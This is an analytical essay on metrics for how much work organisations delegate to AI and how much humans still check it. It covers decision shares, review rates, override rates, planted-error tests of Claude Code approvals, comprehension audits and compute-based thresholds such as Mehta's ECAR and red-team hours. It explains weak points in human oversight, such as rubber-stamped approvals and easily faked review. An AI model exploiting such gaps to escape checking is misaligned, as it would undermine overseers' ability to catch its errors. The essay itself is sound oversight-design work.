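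Companies also have a motive to understate the share. A firm will prefer a low figure if it expects a high one to bring regulation, and few senior researchers will want to report that a model chose their agenda. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for this metric, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. This would spare a company public embarrassment, but a high figure would still draw the regulator's attention.

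Another of their proposals, Metric 14, would be easier to audit. It lists the actions that AI systems may take and the level of human approval each one needs. An auditor could compare the list with the systems' actual settings, without relying on people's memories of meetings. However, the list shows only what AI is allowed to do, not how often it uses each permission. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. They would see serious cause for concern if AI's part in high-stakes decisions grew while defects in AI-generated work increased.

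### Three totals for the same organisations

Suppose a regulator wants one decision share for the invented platform, lender and hospital together. The records are complete and nobody disputes them.

| | All decisions | AI-alone decisions | Share | Value at stake, all decisions | Value at stake, AI-alone decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 100,000,000 | 98,000,000 | 98% | $100 million | $98 million |
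| Lender | 200,000 | 140,000 | 70% | $4,000 million | $2,800 million |
| Hospital | 50,000 | 5,000 | 10% | $2,500 million | $250 million |
| Total | 100,250,000 | 98,145,000 | | $6,600 million | $3,148 million |

Counting every decision equally gives

98,145,000 ÷ 100,250,000 = 97.9%

Averaging the three organisations' shares gives

(98% + 70% + 10%) ÷ 3 = 59.3%

Weighting each decision by the value at stake gives

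$3,148 million ÷ $6,600 million = 47.7%

All three calculations are correct, but they answer different questions. The first gives equal weight to each decision, the second to each organisation and the third to each dollar. Someone who wants to know how likely it is that AI alone made a randomly chosen decision should use 97.9%. An insurer who wants to know how much of the money at stake depends on AI-alone decisions should use 47.7%. More data about the organisations would not help the regulator choose, because the choice depends on what the figure is for.

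None of the three fully measures delegation exposure, because none reflects how hard it would be to take the work back. Each also has its own weakness. The platform makes 99.75% of all the decisions, so the equal count almost entirely reflects deleted posts. If the hospital handed all its treatment decisions to AI, the equal count would rise by less than 0.05 percentage points.

The average would jump to 89.3%. But the average depends on how companies are organised. If the platform split into two companies, each still at 98%, the average of the four shares would be 69%, even though no decision had passed from a person to AI.

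The value-weighted share would also reflect a change at the hospital, rising from 47.7% to 81.8%. But it depends on rough guesses about value. If a wrongly removed post cost $100 on average instead of $1, as it might for a small shop's product listing, the initial share would rise from 47.7% to 77.9%. If a wrong treatment cost $500,000 instead of $50,000, the initial share would fall to 18.5%, because the hospital, which delegates least, would then account for most of the total value.

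### Where a count works

A decision share works well when everybody counts the same standard case. German income tax comes close, because the law defines a case as one assessment a year for each taxpayer or jointly filing couple, and a tax office can't split one assessment into five. The rise from 12.9% to 16.7% therefore means that computers completed nearly four more assessments in every hundred in 2024 than in 2022.

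Such a count passes several of the seven tests. An auditor can check it against records. A fall in the price of computing does not change it unless the tax offices respond by automating more. A ministry can also control it by ordering its offices to send more returns to officials. Those officials are still there, as the German government reported the equivalent of about 96,900 full-time staff in the tax offices in 2024, less than 1% fewer than in 2022.

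The invented lender could lower its share in much the same way. To go from 70% to 50%, it would have to give 40,000 loan decisions a year back to its officers. At ten minutes each, those decisions would take about 6,700 hours, which would require at least four more officers.

The count is still a poor measure of harm, even within one sector. The tax returns that computers complete alone are probably the simple ones, so 16.7% of assessments may involve much less than 16.7% of the tax. Results can also vary while the automated share holds steady. Upstart's fully automated share stayed between 89% and 92% over eight reporting periods, according to figures in Stock Analysis' *Upstart Holdings, Inc. (UPST)*. Yet Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026) forecasts that several batches of its personal loans from 2023 and 2024 will return less than the company had aimed for, and it does not include later batches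 in that warning. A regulator who tracked only the automated share would not have seen this difference.

### Decisions have no natural size

Outside a standard case like the tax return, there is no natural or legal rule for where one decision stops and the next begins. The lender could describe each loan as a single decision or as four: confirm the applicant's identity, verify the income, set the interest rate, and approve or refuse. Suppose AI handles the first three steps alone for every applicant and the final step alone for 70% of them. If each loan counts as four decisions, AI alone makes 740,000 of the lender's 800,000 decisions a year, and the share is 92.5% instead of 70%. The lender could honestly use either description, but a limit on the share would give it a reason to count each loan as one decision.

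Counting several decisions as one also changes AI's share. Suppose 90 million of the platform's 98 million AI-alone removals are copies of 1 million spam messages. If the platform counts each message once, AI makes 9 million decisions and people make 2 million, so AI's share falls from 98% to 82%. At the hospital, one "treatment decision" might be a single dose or a whole course of chemotherapy.

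Anthropic has run into this problem. Its *Economic Index March 2026 report* explains that its programming agent, Claude Code, splits coding work into smaller calls to the API (the interface through which software uses Claude), which the index then labels as distinct tasks. An earlier edition of the index had found that 77% of business uses of the API were automated. By February 2026 the automated share had "decreased sharply", although the company also described coding work as moving from its chat service into more automated API workflows. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* (2026) attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. If that is right, a regulator who read only the percentage would have concluded that businesses were taking work back from AI when they were giving it more.

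The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale when people use AI to write a blog post. Anthropic found that the median chat conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. Each produces one piece of work, but counting human instructions gives 13 for the chat and 1 for the Claude Code session, even though the chat user delegated less.

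Anthropic also has a classifier score the autonomy that users give Claude from 1 to 5 and averages the scores, which has the problem with averaging levels described earlier. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the average on Claude.ai rose from 3.38 to 3.41, as PPC Land notes, while the automated share fell from 45% to 44%. Both changes are small, but the first suggests that people delegated more and the second that they delegated less, even though both come from the same two samples of conversations.

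AI can also shape a decision that is logged as a person's. *Who's in Charge?* found conversations in which Claude wrote complete messages for users to send in their private relationships, sometimes with instructions on when to send them. The users appeared to copy the messages word for word and then came back for more. Some later regretted sending them, saying things like "it wasn't me". A count of decisions made by AI alone would treat each message as a human decision, because a person pressed "send". The study covers personal chats, so it doesn't show that such scripting is common at work.

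However, if almost all of the lender's 200,000 loans counted as AI decisions, as they might under the SCHUFA reasoning, the value-weighted share for the three organisations would rise from 47.7% to 65.9%. The equal-count share would rise only from 97.9% to 98.0%. Neither share measures whether the officers really scrutinise the loans they approve.

### What value weights can and cannot repair

A defender of the decision share can reply that most of these faults come from treating all decisions as equal, and that weighting each decision by the value at stake corrects them. At the assumed values, one treatment decision counts for as much as 50,000 post removals. If the lender counts each loan as four decisions, the four together still put $20,000 at stake, so the lender's total stays at $4 billion no matter how many decisions it splits a loan into.

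German tax audit figures support the case for weighting decisions. In 2024, large firms accounted for 21% of business audits but 69% of the additional tax that auditors found, according to the German federal government. A similar gap could arise at any lender whose automation rate varies by product, as Upstart's does. Suppose a lender makes 96 personal loans of $10,000, 92 of them fully automated, and 4 home loans of $100,000, one of them fully automated. Its automated share is 93% by number of loans but 75% by value ($1.02 million of $1.36 million).

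Weights keep the lender's total at $4 billion, but someone still has to divide the $20,000 among the four steps. The AI-alone share is 70% if all of it goes to the final approval, and 92.5%, the same as without weights, if each step gets a quarter. Either division could be defended, since a wrong income check can make a loan go bad just as a wrong approval can.

Some decisions also govern other decisions. Suppose the lender's managers let AI choose the minimum credit score for a loan, a decision made once a year that affects all 200,000 applications. Counting it at $20,000, the same as one application, would barely change the total, but counting it at $4 billion would make the lender report $8 billion at stake on $4 billion of lending. Many of the decisions that people would least like to lose control of are like this, such as setting a hospital's treatment guidelines or choosing what an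 AI company will research next.

Weighting decisions by the value at stake also leaves out how likely each decision is to be wrong. If AI misjudges 2 loans in 100 and loan officers misjudge 4, giving AI more of the loans raises its weighted share but reduces losses. Adjusting the weights for this would require error rates for people and AI on the same kinds of cases, and those rates change whenever a firm installs a new model.

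Nobody has a good dollar figure for some other decisions, such as a court ruling or a paragraph in a draft law, though Kulveit and colleagues want to track AI's role in both courts and policy-making. Even the platform's $1 per post may miss most of what matters. Across 98 million posts it comes to $98 million, which is a fair estimate if the mistakes are scattered at random across users and subjects. But if the same model wrongly removes posts on one side of an election, each removal may still cost its author about a dollar, and the total leaves out the effect on the vote.

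## Measuring how much people still check

The decision shares are the same whether or not anyone reviews an AI decision after it takes effect. At the invented hospital, a person reviews all 5,000 AI-alone treatment decisions, while at the platform a person reviews one removal in 200. Reviewers can catch some of the AI's mistakes and keep some practice in judging such cases, so a measure of delegation exposure should account for this difference.

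### Review rates and review minutes

The human-review rate is the share of AI decisions that a person checks. By this measure the hospital, at 100%, looks twenty times as careful as the lender, at 5%. But the hospital's reviewers spend 30 seconds on a treatment decision, and the lender's officers spend ten minutes on a loan. Taking the length of a review into account gives a different measure:

review minutes per AI decision = review rate × minutes per review

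This is 5% × 10 = 0.5 for the lender and 100% × 0.5 = 0.5 for the hospital, but only 0.5% × 1 = 0.005 for the platform.

| | Platform | Lender | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-alone decisions a year | 98,000,000 | 140,000 | 5,000 |
| Human-review rate | 0.5% | 5% | 100% |
| Review minutes per AI decision | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total review time a year | 8,167 hours | 1,167 hours | 42 hours |
| AI decisions per full-time reviewer | 21.6 million | 216,000 | 216,000 |
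| Review time per $1,000 at stake | 5 minutes | 1.5 seconds | 0.6 seconds |

The lender and the hospital both average 30 seconds of review per decision. The hospital spends 30 seconds on each decision, which is enough to notice a dose ten times too large but probably not enough to notice that two drugs interact badly. The lender spends ten minutes on one loan in 20, which may be enough to spot a forged payslip, but the other 19 get no review. Dividing review time by the value at stake instead of the number of decisions puts the platform far ahead, because a post puts only $1 at risk.

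Reviewing a sample also lets an organisation estimate how often its AI is wrong, and a fixed number of reviews suits that purpose better than a fixed percentage. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, gives a rule of thumb for supporting a claim that errors are rarer than some acceptable rate *q*. It takes about 3 ÷ *q* reviews in a row that find no fault. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, that means 3,000 clean reviews, whether the lender makes 140,000 AI decisions a year or 14 million. Under a 5% rule, the larger lender would have to do 700,000 reviews, and one that makes 10,000 AI decisions would have to do only 500. The rule of thumb assumes that reviewers notice the faults in the decisions they check.

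Few employers know how many minutes their staff spend on review. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI companies measure this with software that sorts what is on a researcher's screen into categories, one of which is reviewing AI output. They warn that the software would miss mental effort and thinking away from the computer, and that staff may object to it on privacy grounds. Staff could also easily fake review, since an open file looks much the same on screen whether or not anyone is reading it.

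### Machines per supervisor

For machines that run continuously, such as driverless cars, it is easier to count machines per human supervisor. If one remote assistant looks after 20 cars, the ratio of supervisors to machines is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%, the same as the small bank's leverage ratio. The fleet corresponds to the bank's assets and supervision to its capital. A company that doubles its fleet without hiring anyone halves its ratio to 2.5%, as a bank does when it doubles its loans without raising capital. A company below a required ratio could add supervisors or take cars off the road, the equivalents of the bank's two remedies.

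Both ratios describe how much trouble an organisation can absorb at once. If each car needs two minutes of help an hour, 20 cars keep the assistant busy for 40 minutes of every hour. If a power cut raises the need to six minutes per car, the cars need 120 minutes of help an hour, twice what one assistant can give.

Something like this happened in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a blackout knocked out traffic signals. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, Waymo's driverless cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

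An assistant's time is only partly like bank capital. A loss reduces a bank's capital until the owners replace it, while an assistant who spends an hour freeing stuck cars is fully available again the next hour. Capital also covers losses, which an assistant can prevent but not pay for.

California fixes the ratio of supervisors to vehicles only at the first stage. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that require companies to start by testing with a safety driver in the car, which amounts to one supervisor per vehicle. Ordinary cars must cover 50,000 miles this way, and heavy trucks 500,000, before the driver can leave. After that, the rules require remote staff to have licences and training, but the State Assembly's account of the rules includes no limit on how many vehicles one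 remote worker may oversee.

The rules limit waiting time instead. Remote staff must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* dates the emergency-response provisions to July 1, 2026. This may be better than a fixed ratio. Like the leverage ratio, a limit of 20 cars per person would ignore risk, which here means how often a car gets stuck. Under a response-time rule, a company with more reliable cars can run more of them per person. But this rule covers only calls from emergency officials, so a company could comply and still leave everyone else waiting.

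The DMV can now also order a company to shrink its fleet. It lacked this power in August 2023, when cars from the company Cruise blocked emergency responders and one collided with a fire engine, so it negotiated with Cruise, which voluntarily agreed to a 50% cut to its fleet.

### Overrides and disengagements

If the lender knows how many AI decisions its officers review, it can also record how many they change. This is the override rate. Suppose officers review 7,000 loans and change 70, or 1%. The lender might take that as a sign that its AI is very good. Leaving aside cases where an officer wrongly changes a correct decision, however, the override rate is the product of two numbers that the lender can't see separately:

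override rate = AI's error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch

Officers will find errors in 1% of the loans they review if the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and they catch every error, or if it is wrong in 10% of cases and they catch a tenth of the errors. In the first case, no errors survive review and about 1,330 remain among the 133,000 unreviewed loans. In the second, 630 errors survive review and another 13,300 remain among the unreviewed loans.

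Override rates can also change while the AI stays the same. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. Their override rate would have fallen and then risen, but neither change would have shown whether the tool was any good.

California spent years collecting something close to an override rate from companies testing self-driving cars. The companies reported disengagements, meaning switches out of autonomous mode either because the technology had detected a failure or because safety required the test driver to take over. In an early set of reports listed by Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, BMW had 1 disengagement in 638 miles and Ford had 3 in 590. Mercedes-Benz had 336 in 673 miles, or one every two miles. Bosch had 1,442 in 981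 miles, a rate more than 900 times BMW's.

Bosch's cars were probably not 900 times worse. Half of the definition depends on a test driver's opinion of what safety requires, and a company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait. A company can also reduce its disengagements by testing on empty roads. The companies' explanations did not help much either. Waymo often cited "perception discrepancies", and according to Consumer Watchdog, the DMV had to ask for clarification before the company explained that a camera or other sensor had failed to detect an object correctly.

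The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), a carmakers' industry group, also questioned whether disengagements were a valid measure of safety, in comments on draft rules that would have required more data on them. The group had an interest in reporting less, but its objection was sound. Pressure to reduce disengagements could even have made testing more dangerous, since the easiest way to reduce them is for drivers to wait longer before they grab the wheel.

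The 2026 rules ended these reports. The reports had covered only test permits, so a company stopped counting disengagements once it moved to a deployment permit. Companies must now report total miles, system failures, and every time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a person to drive it away, including how many minutes it was stuck. During testing they must also report hard braking, which a sensor can detect without relying on the driver's judgment. The rules define hard braking as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more.

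### Planting errors

Software developers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can have it ask permission before it runs a command, and they approve 97% of these requests. The 3% override rate could reflect a good system, inattentive reviewers, or both. Planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch is the way to tell these explanations apart.

For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work in a practice environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command appeared only on the screen, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused it in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

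Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, and its testers had no code of their own to lose. People protecting their own projects might do better. But the stakes were equally low throughout a session, so low stakes alone don't explain why the testers got worse as they handled more requests.

Doctors also miss planted errors, even though they have more to lose. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

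| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong. The percentages can't be carried over to a working clinic, because the researchers made up the suggestions, and a real product that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40 would presumably lose its users' trust quickly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that found a similar effect. Correct AI advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

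Other experiments have found smaller effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), respondents from the US Military Academy and the general public could change their answers after seeing an AI recommendation. Switches to a wrong recommendation made up 9.0% of outcomes in one sample and 3.9% in the other. The effect may have been smaller because respondents had already committed to an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated output, seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Regulators therefore have no general catch rate to look up, and each organisation would have to measure its own.

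A measured catch rate would distinguish the lender from the hospital, which spend the same average review time per decision. Suppose tests with planted errors show that loan officers catch 60% of mistakes in a ten-minute review and the hospital's reviewers catch 10% in a 30-second review. The lender reviews 5% of decisions, so it catches 5% × 60% = 3% of all its AI's errors. The hospital reviews every decision, so it catches 100% × 10% = 10%. If the hospital's reviewers caught only 2%, the lender would catch the larger share.

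### When users stop approving

The measures so far assume that a person checks decisions one at a time. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes other ways to oversee an agent, treating auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and steering as separate practices. People who work with coding agents seem to move from one to another as they gain experience.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A regulator would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether experienced users check less, depending on whether it tracked approvals or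 interruptions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or a correction, and the second most common was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Anthropic also estimated that, among business customers who use Claude through its API, 73% of the actions Claude took with software tools had a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Claude itself classified the actions, one at a time, and Anthropic cannot see whether a customer has someone check the result later.

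A change in default settings can also break a series like this overnight. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. People now approve far fewer commands in those sessions because another AI checks them instead. Counting the AI's checks as review would make the review rate look steady even though human review has fallen sharply, so a measure of how much people still check should exclude them.

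Permission settings may be more informative than approvals. Chan and colleagues propose listing what AI systems are allowed to do, and they consider these lists among the easiest oversight metrics to start with. Claude Code's settings files work like small versions of such lists. By June 2026, about half of the active users of its command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking for approval. Some of these rules allowed every command. Many others allowed any Python code, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent because a Python program can do nearly anything a command can. An auditor would therefore have to work out what each permission lets an agent do, not just count the permissions.

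### More code, the same number of reviewers

Open-source software provides a rare public record of human review. A programmer who wants to change a project submits a pull request, and others can comment on it line by line before someone merges it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analyses pull requests in more than 2,000 code repositories from AI developers and larger organisations with AI projects. It compares early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters up to June 2026.

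In both periods, someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave each contributor equal weight. Only accounts that submit pull requests in bulk stood out, with a review rate that fell from about 50% to below 30%, though it fell less among projects that were active throughout.

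Human comments per thousand lines of code fell much further, which a regulator who looked only at the review rate would have missed. By June 2026 they were at 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI and 46% for the rest.

Over the same period, the median regular contributor's output of code rose to 2.83 times its earlier level. If reviewers had kept writing the same number of comments, comments per line would have fallen to 1 ÷ 2.83, or 35% of the earlier level. The comparison is rough, because the output figure is a median across contributors, while the figure for comments per line pools all the code. But it suggests that reviewers may have been doing as much work as before while the amount of code to review nearly tripled, much as a bank's leverage ratio falls when its assets grow and its capital doesn't.

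Fewer comments need not mean less attention, because cleaner code gives reviewers less to comment on. Bodkin and colleagues treat the decline as a reason to look more closely. They say that stable figures don't prove that people understand the code, and that no particular number marks the point where people understand too little. Open-source projects may also differ from the leading AI companies, whose review records are private. But some researchers at those companies have described their own habits. The paper quotes Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

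### Testing what reviewers understand

An organisation can judge its reviews by the defects they miss. Chan and colleagues describe "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", in which a company takes a random sample of AI-generated work and records whether a person reviewed each item, what kind of review it was and how much AI helped. The company then tracks the defects that turn up, how serious they are and how long they took to find. If reviewed work had as many defects as unreviewed work of similar difficulty, the reviews would be achieving little.

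Chan and colleagues rate this the most laborious of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies. They also doubt that the results would be comparable, because one company might count a quick glance as human review while another counts only a detailed audit. The plain review rate has the same problem: the invented hospital scores 100% even though each review lasts only 30 seconds. Defects also take time to appear, so a retrospective may reveal a lapse in oversight only months later.

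Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test people directly. An independent auditor picks a piece of AI research work, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and questions the people responsible for it for perhaps ninety minutes. They may use AI to find and display files but not to answer. They must explain how the work is designed, what choices went into it and how it fails, but not model behaviour that the whole field does not yet understand. If they can't, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they can.

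A modest number of audits would reveal a widespread problem. If a share *f* of all work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If the rate is 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. Measuring how common failures are is harder than finding one. If 4 of 17 audits found a failure, the best estimate of the rate would be 24%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 50%. Audits on this scale could trigger an investigation, but they could not show whether a company was just above or below a numerical cap.

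No company has tried them yet, and Bodkin and colleagues concede that the grading rules need work. The invented lender could adopt the idea fairly easily. An auditor could pick 17 reviewed loans and ask the officers why each applicant qualified. An officer who had only clicked "approve" would have little to say, even if the file had been open for a long time.

### Whether to require review at all

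Some financial regulators doubt that keeping a person in the loop is the right aim. Alexander (May 2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board think retaining overall accountability is more important. On this view, a named manager at the lender would answer for all 140,000 AI-alone loans, whether or not an officer had looked at them.

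The evidence on catch rates partly supports them. If an automated check stops 89% of dangerous commands and people stop 14%, a rule that replaced the check with human approval would make the work less safe. It would also produce a high review rate, because people can easily get around any limit on what AI may do alone by approving its actions without really checking them.

Accountability doesn't remove the need for review, though. A manager who answers for 140,000 loans needs to know how often the AI gets them wrong, and the lender's AI can't supply independent evidence of that. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review is no substitute for human understanding until someone shows it is adequate. The checking software is itself code that somebody has to understand. They also cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation,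 which suggests that requiring review and naming someone to blame work better together.

People also seem to review some things better than others. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to run a command, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before starting work. People are clearly reading at least some of the plans, though the ones they reject aren't necessarily faulty. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A sensible requirement would have reviewers spend their limited time on plans, rare decisions with serious consequences, and careful random samples, and leave routine commands to software.

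Review also keeps people who know the work on staff, which matters if anyone wants to take the work back from AI. The platform uses fewer than five full-time moderators for its reviews, but would need about 900 to take removals back from AI. If a regulator required 0.5 minutes of review per AI decision, the rate at the lender and the hospital, the platform would need about 450 reviewers. This would keep a large reserve of moderators, but it would be a very expensive way to check deleted posts worth $1 each.

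## Using compute as the unit

Decision shares and review rates both depend on an organisation's own records, and the organisation can change the figures by splitting one loan decision into four steps or by clicking "approve" without reading. Compute is harder to redefine, because a chip has to do a certain amount of arithmetic to produce an AI's output, and that takes time and electricity however the organisation labels the output. Anyone can also add a hospital's compute to a bank's, since both are counts of arithmetic operations.

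The hardware also comes from very few companies. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* describes the research group Epoch AI's database of AI chip sales, which covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. A regulator counting decisions would have to visit thousands of lenders and hospitals, while one counting compute could start with five chip suppliers and the owners of the largest data centres. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in one country, the United States.

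### FLOP, chip-hours and tokens

Each FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chip does one multiplication and one addition for every weight the model uses, a weight being one of the numbers the model learned in training. So, roughly,

FLOP per token = 2 × weights used

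plus an amount that grows with the length of the text the model has to keep in view. A model that uses 30 billion weights needs about 60 billion FLOP per token. At that rate, the 10¹⁵ FLOP behind each AI decision at the invented hospital would cover about 17,000 tokens, enough to read a patient's notes and reason about them. The platform's 10¹⁰ FLOP per removal would not cover one token, so the platform must be using a far smaller program, and so must the lender.

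Data centre owners are more likely to keep track of chip-hours, the number of chips running multiplied by the hours they run. Newer chips do more per hour than older ones, so analysts convert all chips into "H100 equivalents", based on their performance relative to Nvidia's H100. The world total passed 15 million in January 2026. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million. Both figures are estimates from financial reports and analysts, not direct measurements.

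The same number of FLOP can take very different amounts of chip time, even on identical chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. At each step of generating text, the rack must read all the weights from memory, which takes about 0.87 milliseconds regardless of the number of users. With 100 users, a batch of thousand-token answers takes about 920 milliseconds, and the chips are calculating for only 150 of them. With 870 users, the batch takes 1,300 milliseconds, and the chips are calculating for almost all of that time. Each answer requires the same number of FLOP in both cases, but takes about six times as much chip time with 100 users as with 870.

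Tokens are the easiest of these units to read off a bill, but the compute needed for each token depends on the model and on how much text it has to process. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's latest chips in use at the end of 2025 could have generated 20 billion tokens a second if each request came with 8,000 tokens of text, but only 500 million if each came with 128,000. A regulator would probably want to set limits in FLOP and check them against chip-hours, with some allowance for chips that are not fully used.

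### Thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act already uses training compute as a legal threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model against attacks and reporting serious incidents. A US executive order of October 2023 also relied on training compute, until President Trump repealed it (Osogami, 2025, *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*).

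Outsiders can estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

training FLOP = 6 × weights × tokens of training data

Meta's Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Few of the proposed measures of AI delegation are this easy to check, although Chan and colleagues note that many leading companies stopped disclosing the compute for the main stage of training in 2024. Critics object that the threshold has no scientific basis and that better data or training methods can produce the same abilities with less compute. Osogami accepts these criticisms but still considers training compute one of the most reliable guides to what a conventional language model can do.

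Developers may exceed the EU's threshold if they take on the duties that come with it, so it isn't a cap. It also measures training compute, which is used before anyone delegates a decision. The lender's scoring program decides 140,000 loans a year but probably took very little compute to train, while a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP makes no decisions if nobody uses it. AI makes decisions when somebody runs it, which engineers call inference, so the compute used for inference is a much closer measure of delegation.

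### A bank rule for AI laboratories

The closest thing to a Basel-style measure built on compute uses training compute. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes an early-warning system for leading AI companies, in which three numbers determine how strong each model's safeguards have to be. Bank regulators use "macro-prudential" to describe rules that protect the whole financial system as well as each bank.

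Effective Compute-at-Risk, or ECAR, stands for how far the damage could spread if a model went wrong:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the model's effective training compute. *A* is its autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system seen in the industry so far. *R* is its reach, the share of other systems and users it could affect, relative to the most widely deployed model. A powerful but isolated model would otherwise score almost zero, so Mehta sets a small minimum for *R* above a certain level of capability.

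Mehta gives the invented example of "Model X", which 400 researchers use inside a company. It took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and its autonomy (*A*) is 0.70 and its reach (*R*) 0.15, so its ECAR is 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has only partly disclosed which tools the model can use, so the assessor gives ranges, up to 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach. Mehta's rule is to use the top of each range, which gives 6.4 × 10²⁵, above an illustrative threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier. A company that discloses more can therefore expect a lower score. Disclosing the tools might not bring Model X below the threshold, however, because even if *A* were known to be exactly 0.70, the upper figure for reach would put the score at 5.25 × 10²⁵.

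Cumulative Red-Team Hours, or CRTH, counts how long experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Each group's hours *h* are multiplied by a weight for its independence, *ι*, and another for its access to the model, *α*:

CRTH = sum of *h* × *ι* × *α*

| Testers of Model X | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
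| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The illustrative minimum for the top tier is 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. The safety institute could close the gap with 412 more hours if it had full access to the model, but would need 1,030 with the limited access it has now.

The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) summarises, from 0 to 1, how consistently a model behaves safely across a standard set of hostile prompts and long tasks. It has no explicit formula. Model X scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75, because it refuses bad requests reliably in short exchanges but less reliably in long tasks under unfamiliar conditions.

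As a result, Model X loses write access to the company's software pipeline until an independent audit, and the company may not give it more users or tools. Mehta calls such requirements, and the extra time and money for testing, "buffers". They restrict a model or help people understand it better, but they do not absorb losses as bank capital does.

Safeguards are meant to tighten as capability grows, so a model with more training compute has a higher ECAR, other things being equal, and faces stricter controls. Mehta also proposes a Capability Surge Index, which tracks how fast total ECAR is rising across the most important laboratories, along with benchmark results and tests for dangerous capabilities. The index copies a Basel rule under which regulators can demand more capital when credit grows unusually fast relative to GDP. When the index jumps, the authority must decide publicly whether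 to raise requirements for everyone. A model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities can face tighter controls at once.

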